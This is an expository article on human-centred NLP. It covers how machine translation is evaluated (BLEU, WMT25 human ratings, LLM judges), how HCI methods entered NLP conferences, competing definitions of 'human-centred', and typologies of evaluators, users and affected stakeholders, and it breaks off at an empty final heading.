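# Human-centred NLP and the difference between evaluators and affected users

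## How language technology is evaluated

Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field of building and studying computer systems that handle human language, such as translators, summarisers and chatbots. Most NLP work now uses large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce language and underlie today's chatbots.

Human-centred NLP is a movement within NLP whose supporters want researchers to study how systems affect the people who use them or are subject to them. They distinguish evaluators, who judge a system's output for researchers and have no stake of their own in it, from the people whose work, health, money or standing the system changes. Much of the movement's criticism concerns how the field tests its systems.

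Machine translation is a convenient example because its researchers have held a public competition every year since 2006, now at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They publish the scores and many details of how they obtained them.

### A benchmark and a word-counting metric

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes one for machine translation. For translation out of English, the organisers gathered about 9,000 words each of several kinds of text, including news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech. They preferred recent texts, which were less likely to be in the systems' training data, and where they had enough material they kept the passages that a model predicted would be hardest to translate.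 Human translators wrote reference translations for most of the language pairs. Sixty systems then translated the same texts.

The simplest way to score the results is with an automatic metric, a program that rates output without a human rater. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). Their premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by counting the words and runs of words the two share.

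Counting the words and word pairs that a translation shares with a reference can favour a wrong translation. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat," the translation "There is a cat on the mat" shares five of its seven words and two of its six neighbouring word pairs ("on the" and "the mat") with it. "The cat is not on the mat" shares six of its seven words and four of its six pairs, so it gets the higher count even though it means the opposite of the reference.

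Papineni and colleagues never meant the metric for single sentences. They pooled the counts over a whole test set, on the reasoning that such accidents cancel out when every system faces the same texts. The full calculation runs as follows. For runs of one, two, three and four words, the program divides the number of matching runs by the number of runs in the output, which gives four fractions, p₁ to p₄. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, so an output of "the" seven times over scores 2/7 and not 7/7. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and multiplies it by a penalty for short output:

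BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is longer than the references, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the closest references. The result lies between 0 and 1. In the original experiment, on about 500 sentences, three commercial systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09, and two human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26. Human judges ranked the five in the same order.

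That test had wide gaps between poor machines and competent people. The gaps have since closed, and Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, points out that comparing output with a human reference stops making sense once the output may be better than the reference. (NLG, natural language generation, is the part of NLP concerned with producing text.) Researchers still make the comparison out of habit. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of the translation papers. Many translation papers also use COMET, a newer metric based on a model trained to imitate human scores.

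### An LLM as the judge

A more recent option is to give an LLM the source text and the translation and ask it for a score. The WMT25 organisers did this with GPT-4.1 and Command A, without giving either model a reference translation. They combined these scores with those of three trained metrics into one automatic ranking, which they used to pick about 18 systems per language pair for people to rate.

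Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. The decline does not necessarily mean that LLM judges replaced human evaluation, because papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely than the rest to include human ratings as well. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge compared its verdicts with human ones. In a smaller set of papers that the team read by hand, LLM judges' ratings correlated moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

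### What a human evaluation involves

Researchers still use human ratings as the standard for checking other evaluation methods. At WMT25, the evaluators differed by language. Microsoft supplied professional translators and linguists for Chinese and Japanese; Charles University in Prague used linguists, researchers and students for Czech; and a crowd platform provided paid bilingual speakers for six languages, including Ukrainian, Serbian and Maasai. Forty people rated the Japanese translations, but only one rated the German translations.

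For most languages, evaluators saw a document's source paragraphs beside a system's translation, along with the video or screenshot if the text came from one. They highlighted each error, marked it as minor or major, and then scored the paragraph from 0 to 100. Each batch took about an hour and mixed output from several systems. The organisers collected two ratings per paragraph, averaged all of each system's ratings into one number, and tested which adjacent systems in the ranking differed significantly.

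Evaluators partly decide for themselves what a score means. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the meaning with written anchors. A score of 65 to 80 means that a translation has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading, while a score of 0 to 20 means that it is unusable without complete retranslation.

Human evaluation changed the results a great deal. A system named Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human evaluators placed it between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese, and for English to Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues suspect the cause was its training signal, which came from an automatic metric and an LLM judge closely related to those used in the ranking. They also note that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic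 tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, an error that an Egyptian reader notices at once but that a metric with no information about the target language would probably miss.

### How far to trust the ratings

People catch things that metrics miss, but their ratings are noisy. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators independently score the same English-to-Japanese translations. Two evaluators differed on average by 17 to 20 points out of 100, depending on how many translations they saw side by side. When the same evaluator scored a translation again, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points. When evaluators saw one translation at a time, the average scores of the top eight of the ten contenders were within ten points of each other. A single rating is therefore nearly useless for telling good systems apart, and ratings must be averaged over many paragraphs. Showing three translations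 together reduced both the disagreement and the time per paragraph (from 78 seconds to 54), and WMT (2026) planned to adopt side-by-side rating for its next round.

Averaging doesn't help with errors that evaluators fail to see. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators went over texts that WMT evaluators had already marked. The translators found 90% of the errors the WMT evaluators had marked, but the WMT evaluators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Some of that difference may be due to strictness rather than skill, because people don't agree very well about where an error lies. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.51 between two rounds of human marking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The overlap between LLMs and humans was lower, at 0.39 to 0.44.

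Studies differ in what they ask evaluators to rate and how they define it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a review of 165 papers by Howcroft and colleagues, who found 204 named qualities of text and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study. Five studies gave no definitions. Most panels had five members or fewer, usually clinicians from one specialty, and in some studies those clinicians rated how understandable an answer would be to patients.

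Reiter writes that many such studies cannot be replicated, in part because the original researchers don't support the attempt. The design of the rating screen may also make replication harder. Usability experts inspected four interfaces from past studies for *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces* (2025), which recommends design changes to make responses more consistent.

Reiter raises a newer worry that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, may have a chatbot do the rating, leaving the researcher with an LLM judge without knowing it. Reiter gives no figure for how often this happens, but it is one reason researchers increasingly ask knowledgeable people to mark specific errors and rely less on quick scores from a crowd.

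### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

In 1995, Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers distinguished intrinsic evaluation, which assesses a system's output, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures the output's effect on some task. The distinction applies to all of these methods. BLEU and LLM judges are intrinsic, and nearly all human ratings are too, though less obviously. For example, an evaluator who gives a translated repair manual 85 points is doing intrinsic evaluation, while a researcher who gives the manual to a mechanic and records whether the pump works afterwards is doing extrinsic evaluation.

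The anchors that Zouhar and colleagues wrote come close to measuring a translation's effect on users, since they describe how much proofreading it needs. But the evaluator only estimates the proofreading, and nobody actually does it or times it.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, Blodgett, Cheung and colleagues (2024) teach the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation as one of the basic ways to sort evaluation techniques. They criticise current practice for leaving out people's needs and the technology's actual impact on them. An extrinsic test can still leave these out, because it can take place in a laboratory with volunteers who don't need the system's help. Impact evaluation measures how a deployed system changes outcomes in real use.

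### From 1990 to 2026

Reiter, who completed a PhD in language generation in 1990, later reviewed the 25 papers from that year's international conference on the subject and found that none contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Authors instead argued for their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds. One paper combined two theories of grammar and argued, without giving any numbers, that the result was better at handling words that depend on each other across a long sentence.

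By 2000 papers at the conference used human ratings, metrics and some task-based (extrinsic) studies, and no method was standard. Ten years later the field had settled on shared tasks, in which many teams run their systems on the same test data, and on metrics that count overlapping words. Reviewers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE, a similar metric, in a summarisation paper. Human evaluation had become unusual at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. WMT still used it, as did language generation researchers, who had evidence that metrics were unreliable for their work. By 2020 evaluation had become a research topic in its own right, and both best papers at that year's generation conference were about it.

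LLMs then changed the standards again. Their text is almost always fluent, so readability ratings are of little use, and researchers look instead for false statements and omissions. Models may also have memorised any test set that is on the internet, so some researchers keep their test data private. Reiter describes evaluation in 2026 as including LLM judges, error marking by experts, safety tests and methods from medicine. This is one researcher's account, and it relies on a small conference for the early years, but the counts by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues support it on the recent rise of LLM judges.

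Reiter expects safety to matter much more over the next decade, and average scores are a poor measure of it. A medical system that gives good answers in 99.9% of cases and harmful ones in the other 0.1% would score very well on a benchmark, but Reiter considers it unacceptable.

### Three kinds of harm

Not all harm from language technology is as plain as a dangerous medical answer. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds.

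An allocative harm occurs when a system's output deprives people of a resource or an opportunity. For example, a program that screens job applications does allocative harm when it ranks people lower because their English seems foreign, and they lose an interview as a result.

A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out. For example, Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation system that chooses "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse adds a stereotype that was not in the original sentences.

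A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group of people than for another. The WMT25 ratings show a gap in translation quality that is likely to cause this harm. Claude 4, a 2025 model, averaged 90.0 points for English to Serbian, slightly above the human translation at 88.7, but 47.8 for English to Icelandic, where the human translation averaged 87.5. An Icelandic speaker who relies on it to read an English contract gets a much worse service than a Serbian speaker does, though the ratings don't measure the consequences for either of them.

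## How human-centred NLP became a research area

Supporters of human-centred NLP took most of their methods from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology and how to design it for them. Since 2021 they have organised workshops, a conference theme and a permanent reviewing area on combining NLP with HCI, though they do not fully agree on what "human-centred" means.

### What NLP took from HCI

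In the 1980s, HCI researchers began to argue for human-centred design, in which designers start from the people who will use a product and consult them throughout. Heuer and Buschek (2021), in *Methods for the Design and Evaluation of HCI+NLP Systems*, describe the version in the international standard ISO 9241-210. Designers work closely with users to specify the requirements and the context in which people will use the system, develop a solution and evaluate it, and then repeat the cycle.

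Donald Norman gave the field two of its basic concepts in 1988. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make a machine do what you want. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what the machine has done. Machine translation has an extreme gulf of evaluation. Someone who uses it because they can't write Icelandic often can't tell whether the Icelandic it produces is right, and the system's average benchmark score doesn't help them judge a particular sentence.

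Value-sensitive design followed in the 1990s. Its founder, Batya Friedman, wanted designers to ask from the start whose values a system would affect, and which ones, such as privacy or autonomy. That includes indirect stakeholders, people a system affects even though they don't use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an LLM that helps doctors write clinical notes. The LLM affects patients, and may also affect their families, their insurers and the hospital's administrators.

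NLP researchers had little contact with this work for a long time. Heuer and Buschek, who come from HCI, write that researchers in their field involve a small number of people directly and deeply, while NLP researchers involve many more people indirectly, as providers of training data or judges of output. Heuer and Buschek would like HCI to copy NLP's use of free datasets, standard metrics and results that other researchers can compare with their own.

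### The first workshops

The first workshop on bridging HCI and NLP took place in April 2021, alongside the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The organisers asked for short papers, including works in progress and "provocations", on topics such as disagreement among the people who label data, accessibility for disabled users, and participatory design. The North American chapter's conference, NAACL, hosted the second workshop in July 2022. The organisers especially invited graduate students and early-career researchers in their announcement, *Bridging Human-Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing*.

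Heuer and Buschek's paper for the first workshop starts from an unpublished fake-news detector that classified articles by writing style. The detector worked well by NLP standards, with F1 scores of 80 and above. (F1 combines the share of fake articles that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) In pilot studies, however, its explanations meant little to users, even educated ones. Heuer and Buschek conclude that researchers who build such a system must show that the way it reaches its results helps its intended users.

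They propose five methods:

- **User studies.** Researchers check whether users understand the system's output and its explanations.
- **Co-creation.** Users help shape the system from the beginning, including the choice of problem.
- **Experience sampling.** A phone app prompts people during the day to describe what they are doing or to donate some of their messages. The researchers get text with its context, and the writers have a say in what they share.
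- **Crowdsourced evaluation.** A researcher starts a benchmark with one click, and remote workers then carry out the tasks.
- **User models.** A program imitates users so that researchers can run quick tests without them. Buschek and colleagues had recorded 156 people writing emails with the help of phrase suggestions, and such data could train a model of how people choose among suggestions.

These methods involve users to different degrees. Co-creation gives users some control over the research, while a user model lets researchers test a system without them. Heuer and Buschek say that such models can't replace people, and propose them only for quick checks of certain aspects of a design. Crowdsourced evaluation does involve people, but only as paid evaluators unless the researcher recruits workers who happen to need the system.

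Heuer and Buschek also found no good example of a collaboration that contributed to both HCI and NLP. HCI researchers mostly applied existing language technology, and NLP researchers who wanted to contribute to HCI usually presented no user studies. This is their impression from a brief review of earlier work, and they give no count.

### The NAACL 2022 theme

NAACL made "Human-Centered Natural Language Processing" the special theme of its 2022 conference. A special theme is a topic that the organisers choose for one year and give its own track. In their call for papers, the organisers asked for work that would "center people in the research questions asked and the methods used".

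They explained which papers would fit the theme and which belonged in the regular track. Semantic parsing, for example, turns a sentence into a formal representation such as a database query. A paper on a new training technique for parsers, tested only on standard benchmarks, belongs in the regular track even if the researcher's goal is to help people find information. A study of how users adjust their trust in the parser's predictions would fit the theme. Similarly, a translation benchmark for neglected languages is regular work even if its makers want to help the speakers, but it could qualify if the makers used participatory design to choose the texts and the evaluation methods.

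The organisers also listed 14 earlier papers as examples, eight from HCI and accessibility venues and only five from NLP venues. The list includes a spellchecker for people with dyslexia and a storytelling system for children with complex communication needs, both from 2015. So people were doing this research well before it had a name at NLP conferences, but many published it elsewhere.

Theme papers had their own review form and reviewers with expertise in NLP and HCI. Jeff Bigham, who had worked on the dyslexia spellchecker, chaired the track. Separate reviewing probably made a difference, because NLP and HCI researchers have different standards for a good study. A reviewer who usually sees test sets with thousands of sentences may dismiss an interview study with 15 people as too small.

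According to NAACL's *Main Conference Review Process*, the human-centred NLP theme drew 52 submissions, and the conference accepted 14 of them, or 27%. Across all areas, it accepted about a fifth of the papers submitted for review. It accepted about 41% of the papers that reached the final decision, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the theme's, because authors in other areas could see their reviews and withdraw before that point, while theme authors submitted directly to the conference. The theme's 14 papers made up 3% of the 442 in the main programme, which also included 23 on machine translation and 37 on dialogue systems.

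### A permanent area

The next year, "Human-Centered NLP" was a regular subject area in ACL's call for papers for *EMNLP 2023* (the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, one of the field's largest). A tutorial at the conference, *Designing, Evaluating, and Learning from Humans Interacting with NLP Models* (2023), covered running usability studies, designing interfaces, and improving models through their interactions with people. Blodgett, Cheung and colleagues gave their tutorial on human-centred evaluation at EMNLP 2024.

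ACL Rolling Review, the shared system through which the main NLP conferences now review papers, added human-centred NLP as an area in April 2024. Its editors say in *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) that they added it "in response to many requests". The area's keywords include participatory work with communities, design around users or their values, and evaluation centred on people, but also culture, human factors, interaction between people and AI, and "human-in-the-loop" systems.

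The keywords are much looser than the NAACL call. "Human-in-the-loop" covers any system in which people correct or guide a model, whether or not the researcher asks what those people gain from it. The NAACL organisers also gave examples of what falls outside the theme, and the keyword list has none.

By 2025 the area had a small but regular place at ACL's annual meeting. ACL's *Conference Overview* for that year shows that it had a poster session, a session of talks, and one of the five panels on the last day of the main conference. A forum post by Joanne (2025), *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*, lists the six largest areas and puts every other area at 6% or less of the main papers. Human-centred NLP is not among the six, so on these figures it had at most about 100 of the 1,699 papers.

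ACL is growing so quickly that an area could publish a third more papers than the year before without gaining any share of the programme. The conference accepted 2,296 main papers for its 2026 meeting, according to the proceedings, *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). The area also has a new name in ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026, "Human-AI Interaction/Cooperation and Human-Centric NLP", which puts research on how people and AI systems work together under the same heading.

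### Four meanings of "human-centred"

Researchers use the name "human-centred NLP" for at least four different kinds of work. A hospital might use machine translation for the discharge letters it gives patients.

Some researchers would study how the patients' language differs and adapt the letters to each patient. This was the aim of UserNLP, an April 2022 workshop on "user-centered" NLP. In the *UserNLP* call for papers, the organisers objected to "one-size-fits-all" models because people from different groups and cultures write differently and read the same words differently. In *Proceedings of the 1st Human-Centered Large Language Modeling Workshop* (2024), the workshop's organisers similarly ask how to build the personal, social and cultural context of authors and audiences into LLMs.

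A system can model people closely without serving them. The UserNLP organisers suggested applications such as inferring users' social and demographic characteristics and identifying deceptive users. A patient might welcome a letter in familiar words but not want the hospital's software to estimate their income or assess whether they are lying. The organisers recognised the danger and listed privacy and stereotyping among the subjects for discussion.

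Other researchers would keep people in the training loop. Bilingual nurses might correct the translated letters, and the developers would train the next version on the corrections. The *Call for Participation* that ACL published for the fourth HCI+NLP workshop, held in November 2025, made this the special theme. The theme concerned post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers have often used people's ratings of answers for this, but leading laboratories increasingly use ratings from another AI model, along with synthetic data. The organisers asked what role people should keep, given that they are the ones who use the systems or feel their effects. They suggested topics including more efficient ways to learn people's preferences and new forms of feedback, but a researcher could work on either without finding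 out whether any user was better off.

A third group would design for the patients. They would watch patients read the letters and might notice, for example, that many overlook the dose of a medicine. They would then change the wording or layout and test the letter again. This is the human-centred design of the 1980s, and most of the NAACL organisers' examples fit it.

Finally, some researchers would involve patients before deciding what to build. The patients might say that a better letter wouldn't meet their needs, because their questions come up a week later and nobody at the hospital answers the phone in their language. Their participation would then change the research question as well as the product.

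These approaches overlap rather than compete. Diyi Yang, for example, helped organise UserNLP, spoke at the second HCI+NLP workshop, co-edited the proceedings of the fourth, and is an author of the 2026 survey by Ziems and colleagues. But the differences matter when a researcher calls a project human-centred, because a reader can't tell from the word alone whether any patient has benefited, or has even seen a letter.

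### A definition that requires participation

Researchers at NEC Laboratories Europe tried to settle the question by choosing the last of these meanings. In *Human-Centric Research for NLP* (2022), Kotnis, Gashteovski and colleagues call research human-centric if "human stakeholders, in addition to the researcher, actively participate in the research project". They divide a project into four stages at which outsiders can take part:

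1. **Problem definition.** The researchers study what the intended users need, rather than trusting their own intuition, and look for what existing methods fail to provide.
2. **Data collection.** Outsiders help plan and gather the data, or the researchers plan it around what outsiders told them at the first stage.
3. **Model building.** Outsiders contribute before or after training, or while the model is running.
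4. **Evaluation.** The researchers test the system against requirements that outsiders have set.

Paying people to rate output does not satisfy the definition. Kotnis and colleagues discuss a popular summarisation dataset that pairs news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with bullet-point summaries. Its creators chose the material because it was easy to obtain. Kotnis and colleagues argue that a team that trains a model on this dataset and then asks people to rate the summaries is still not doing human-centric research if the team alone decided how the rating would work. They say the same of a study by Hsu and Tan, who looked for summaries that help people make decisions, because nobody outside the research team took an active part. They would prefer a team to interview lawyers, for instance, and then work on quickly showing them whether a legal text is relevant to their current case.

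For the evaluation stage, they recommend three steps. A team first runs automatic tests to see whether the output is reasonable. It then recruits lay people for a simplified task, since doctors and other specialists are expensive and hard to find. Finally, real users test whether the system solves their problem. Most human evaluation in NLP stops at the second step.

This works badly as a definition, though it is sensible practical advice. Suppose researchers use the hospital's records to compare patients who received machine-translated letters with patients who received letters translated by a professional, and find that the first group took the wrong dose more often. If no patient had helped plan the study, it would not count as human-centric research, even though it measures harm to the people the definition is meant to protect.

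The definition also covers projects that it probably shouldn't. Lawyers might help a team choose a problem and collect documents, and the team might then report only how many words its summaries share with a reference summary. The project qualifies because outsiders took an active part, even though nobody has checked whether it helped a lawyer. Kotnis and colleagues say that the purpose of human-centric research is to benefit stakeholders, but they require only participation, which does not guarantee a benefit.

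In defence of Kotnis and colleagues, patients who help plan a study can point out harms that researchers would miss. Hospital records may show a wrong dose, but will probably not show that a badly worded letter frightened somebody. Kotnis and colleagues also suggest asking about outcomes, such as whether a summary helps readers decide faster or more accurately, and they call their definition a working one. Even so, the NAACL criterion seems better. It requires people to be at the centre of the questions and methods, so it can admit both the study of hospital records and a project that patients helped to plan.

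### The programme for large language models

Ziems and colleagues, a group of more than 50 people at Stanford University, extended the programme to LLMs in May 2026. Their main argument is that developers tend to deal with human concerns during post-training, when they have already made most of the important decisions. Ziems and colleagues want developers to consider people at every stage, from choosing training data to maintaining a product already in use.

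They also count more people as stakeholders than most earlier writers did. Besides users, indirect stakeholders and developers, they include data workers. Some label data or rank a model's answers. Others look for harmful material so that developers can remove it, and may spend long periods reading disturbing text. The group also includes everyone whose writing developers collected from the web, mostly without their knowledge.

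They recommend three families of HCI methods that NLP researchers seldom use: experiments that measure effects on people, participatory research, and qualitative methods such as interviews. To Norman's two gulfs they add the "gulf of envisioning" described by Subramonyam and colleagues (2024), which is the gap between what a person hopes to do with an LLM and the instructions they write. People often leave out details that the model needs, and then get an answer that doesn't suit them.

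The survey's most detailed example is GPTCoach, a chatbot that encourages people to exercise. Jörke and colleagues, who built it, began by interviewing health experts and possible users rather than simply having a model produce advice from a user's data. The experts told them that good coaches avoid unsolicited advice and help clients work out their own goals and obstacles. Standard chatbots don't behave this way, so the team designed GPTCoach to do so. After a laboratory study, trained experts hired by the team reviewed all the transcripts and judged more than 93% of the chatbot's conversational strategies to be either neutral or consistent with motivational interviewing, the coaching method it was meant to follow.

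The interviews changed what the team built. But the 93% is a rating of the chatbot's side of the conversation, and does not measure whether anyone exercised more. A coaching expert is a better judge of the chatbot's responses than a crowdworker, but is still an evaluator rather than an affected user.

Ziems and colleagues admit that LLM development "rarely centers humans" and that participatory research is slow, because researchers must first earn a community's trust. Their survey offers recommendations and some worked examples, but it does not show that following the whole programme produces better results for users. It covers personalisation, learning from preferences, safety and the inner workings of models, so it includes all four meanings of "human-centred".

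### Is it really human-centred?

In December 2024, before the Stanford survey came out, Spencer argued in *Human-Centric NLP or AI-Centric Illusion?* that most work described as human-centred NLP was really about AI. In Spencer's view, researchers collect information about people mainly to improve a model's performance, and human abilities become one more benchmark. Spencer cites three papers as evidence.

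In a 2020 study, Takmaz and colleagues recorded where people looked while describing a picture, and used the recordings to improve a program that writes captions rather than to benefit the participants. Spencer objects that the researchers reduce human attention to eye movements and discuss no practical use for the result.

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in the same year, is a weaker example. It is a method for testing whether a model has specific linguistic abilities. Its user studies measured how many tests people could write and how many bugs they could find with it. Spencer rightly complains that the studies did not look at the experience of people who use language technology, but CheckList is a tool for people who test models, and those testers are the users in the studies. Kotnis and colleagues had cited it as a human-centric component of NLP research, so Spencer's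 criticism applies more to the label "human-centric" than to the paper.

The third paper, Ramponi's 2024 article on the language varieties of Italy, seems a poor example of using people to improve a model. Spencer calls its approach technology-first and says that it lacks a clear framework for letting communities set priorities. But Ramponi argues for moving from machine-centred to speaker-centred research and for participatory work with local communities, though one can fault the proposal for being vague.

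Three hand-picked papers can't show what most of a field does, and Spencer gives no counts. The fourth HCI+NLP workshop is a somewhat better test, because its authors chose a venue devoted to joining the two fields. *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Bridging Human-Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) contains papers of both kinds.

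Some of them fit Spencer's description closely. In *Cognitive Feedback*, researchers recorded brain signals from people as they read, inferred their preferences, and used these to train a model without asking for explicit ratings. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used data from ordinary people's phone use to train software that operates a phone, and stress that this costs 1% as much as traditional approaches. Kovalchuk, Li and Fedrushkov built an "artificial" developer to predict whether human programmers would accept generated code.

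Other researchers studied users in some depth. Chaitra C R, Voora and colleagues asked 15 people on low incomes in India to look for information about welfare schemes, using both a form-based government app and a voice chatbot the researchers had built. They compared how long the tasks took and which system people preferred, and concluded that the chatbot suited people with limited literacy better. Sayeedi, Haque and colleagues surveyed 109 students about search engines and LLMs, interviewed 12 of them, and built a prototype that combines the two. Both studies report results about people, but they are small, and a preference for a prototype does not show that it improves anyone's life.

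Spencer therefore describes a recognisable part of the work accurately but wrongly treats it as nearly the whole. The critique is more useful as a warning about the label than as an objection to the research. Using people's behaviour to improve a model is acceptable, and users may well benefit. The problem is calling the work human-centred and assuming that they do. The NAACL organisers had tried to prevent this in 2022 by refusing to accept a good motive as sufficient. Spencer's remedies, involving users from the start and assessing practical benefit, are close to what Ziems and colleagues recommend.

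Some projects do not fit clearly into either category. Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues measured how long people took to correct text that a grammar checker had already edited, which is time a writer really has to spend. They then used the measurements to build a program that estimates correction time, so that researchers can rank new grammar checkers without timing anyone. The program's scores are predictions rather than records of what happened to people, and they will remain a good guide to people's time only as long as new tools and writers resemble those in the original data.

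## The difference between an evaluator, a user and an affected person

Researchers who study gender bias in machine translation have stated the difference between evaluators and users most plainly. The English word "friend" can refer to a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation has to use either *amigo* or *amiga*, and translation systems tend to choose the masculine. A woman who uses one of these systems to translate her biography may get a text that refers to her as a man, which she then has to correct.

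Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) review this research in *What the Harm?* under the heading "Where are the people? Evaluator != User" ("!=" means "is not equal to"). They found that few researchers involved people at all, and that those who did mostly asked them to judge translations. Hardly anyone had studied the people affected by the translations.

### Who took part in 105 papers

In April 2024, Savoldi and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers with a term for machine translation and either "gender" or "bias" in the title or abstract. They found 251, of which 96 also matched words such as "user", "survey" or "participant". They sorted the papers by hand and discarded 146 on other topics, such as "inductive bias", the assumptions a learning algorithm makes. They checked the remaining 105, all on how machine translation handles people's gender, for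 human involvement, including those that had not matched the extra words.

Only 24 of the 105 used people to assess bias:

- In 18 papers, people judged the output. They were often expert linguists, and the researchers wanted either to check an automatic bias metric against human judgement or to find problems that metrics miss.
- In 5 papers, the researchers surveyed groups of users whom the bias could affect.
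- One paper was participatory. Gromann and colleagues (2023) worked with a community and other stakeholders on what gender-fair translation should look like.

The appendix lists two more papers with human judges, both from early 2024, which the count of 18 seems to leave out. Including them would raise the total to 26.

Savoldi and colleagues call the studies with human judges model-centric because the results describe how a model behaves. In a human-centred evaluation, the results describe what happens to people, such as the time they lose or the decisions they make. Suppose a linguist finds that a system has referred to 60 out of 100 women as men. This finding measures the system's behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of the women would notice, how long they would spend on corrections, or whether some would send off the wrong version.

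The five surveys did ask people about their own preferences, but all dealt with non-binary language. One team asked how systems should translate new English pronouns such as "ze" and "xe", and another looked at how much overall quality people would give up for inclusive wording. None was mainly about the masculine default, which many studies had documented by then.

These figures cover one topic in one archive. Researchers in HCI and translation studies often publish elsewhere, so the review probably misses some work with users, and Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could have added to it. Still, the review is fairly strong evidence of what NLP researchers themselves do. About three-quarters of the papers involved no people, even though their topic is harm to people.

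### Six ways to take part

"Evaluator" and "user" don't cover everyone who appears in NLP research. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) went through 6,776 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that employed crowdworkers. Evaluation made up 43% of the workers' tasks and labelling 34%. The remaining 23% was production, or writing new material such as captions, stories or translations.

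An annotator labels existing text, for instance by marking the nouns in a sentence or deciding whether a tweet is sarcastic. Developers often train a model on the labels. Many researchers use "annotator" for anyone who does paid work on data, so Shmueli and colleagues avoid the word.

Raters are the most common kind of evaluator. They score or rank a system's output against criteria such as fluency, as people did with translations for WMT. Someone who marks errors in a system's output works like an annotator but is also an evaluator, because the marks are a judgement of the system.

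A test participant carries out a task while researchers measure the participant, for example by timing them or recording their decisions. The task may be realistic, but the researchers have set it, whereas a user works with a system for their own purposes.

The other two roles don't require any contact with the system. Indirect stakeholders are affected by other people's use of it, and data subjects are people whose words go into it, most often because developers collected those words from the web for training.

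### Bender's typology

The division into direct and indirect stakeholders comes from value-sensitive design. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a direct stakeholder as anyone who interacts with a system or its output. The term is a little broader than "user" because it includes, for example, a patient who reads a machine-translated letter, even though the hospital ran the software.

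The linguist Emily Bender applied this division to language technology in a 2019 talk. Bender (2019), in *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, distinguishes five positions in which a person can come to harm:

- **Direct, by choice.** Someone decides to use a voice assistant, but it doesn't understand their dialect. Or they rely on a translation system for important information, and it gives no sign of how reliable it is.
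- **Direct, not by choice.** A virtual agent conducts a job interview and gives the applicant a low score because of how they speak, although their answers were good.
- **Indirect, as the subject of a query.** Someone puts another person's words into a translation system, which gets them wrong, and the police arrest the writer. Bender takes this case from a newspaper report of October 2017.
- **Indirect, as a contributor to a large body of text.** Software that identifies languages fails to recognise a community's dialect, so a programme that watches social media for signs of disease doesn't work there.
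- **Indirect, as the subject of stereotypes.** A restaurant's good reviews count for less than they should because the system has learned from web text to think badly of the cuisine's name.

Whether people can choose to use a system matters for evaluation as well as for ethics. People who choose a voice assistant and find that it can't understand them will probably stop using it, so a survey of current users will miss them. A job applicant can't opt out of an employer's software, and may not even know that it was at fault.

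In a later version of the scheme, Bender (2020) also counts annotators and crowdworkers as direct stakeholders. *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (Bender, 2024) presents a version developed with Alexandra D'Arcy that distinguishes between harm from using a technology and harm from developing it. Annotators can be harmed during development if a client withholds their pay or they have to read traumatic material, and some annotators are prisoners or minors.

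Annotators and raters have a stake in their job, but mostly not in the output they evaluate. A rater who gives a translated contract 40 points, for example, will never have to sign the contract. The exception is workers who look for harmful output, because reading it can harm them directly.

Ziems and colleagues list much the same stakeholders, but they also draw attention to power. Annotators apply the labels, but a project manager or client often decides which values the labels should express. End users are one of the largest groups, but they have little influence over how developers build the system.

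### Three questions that separate the roles

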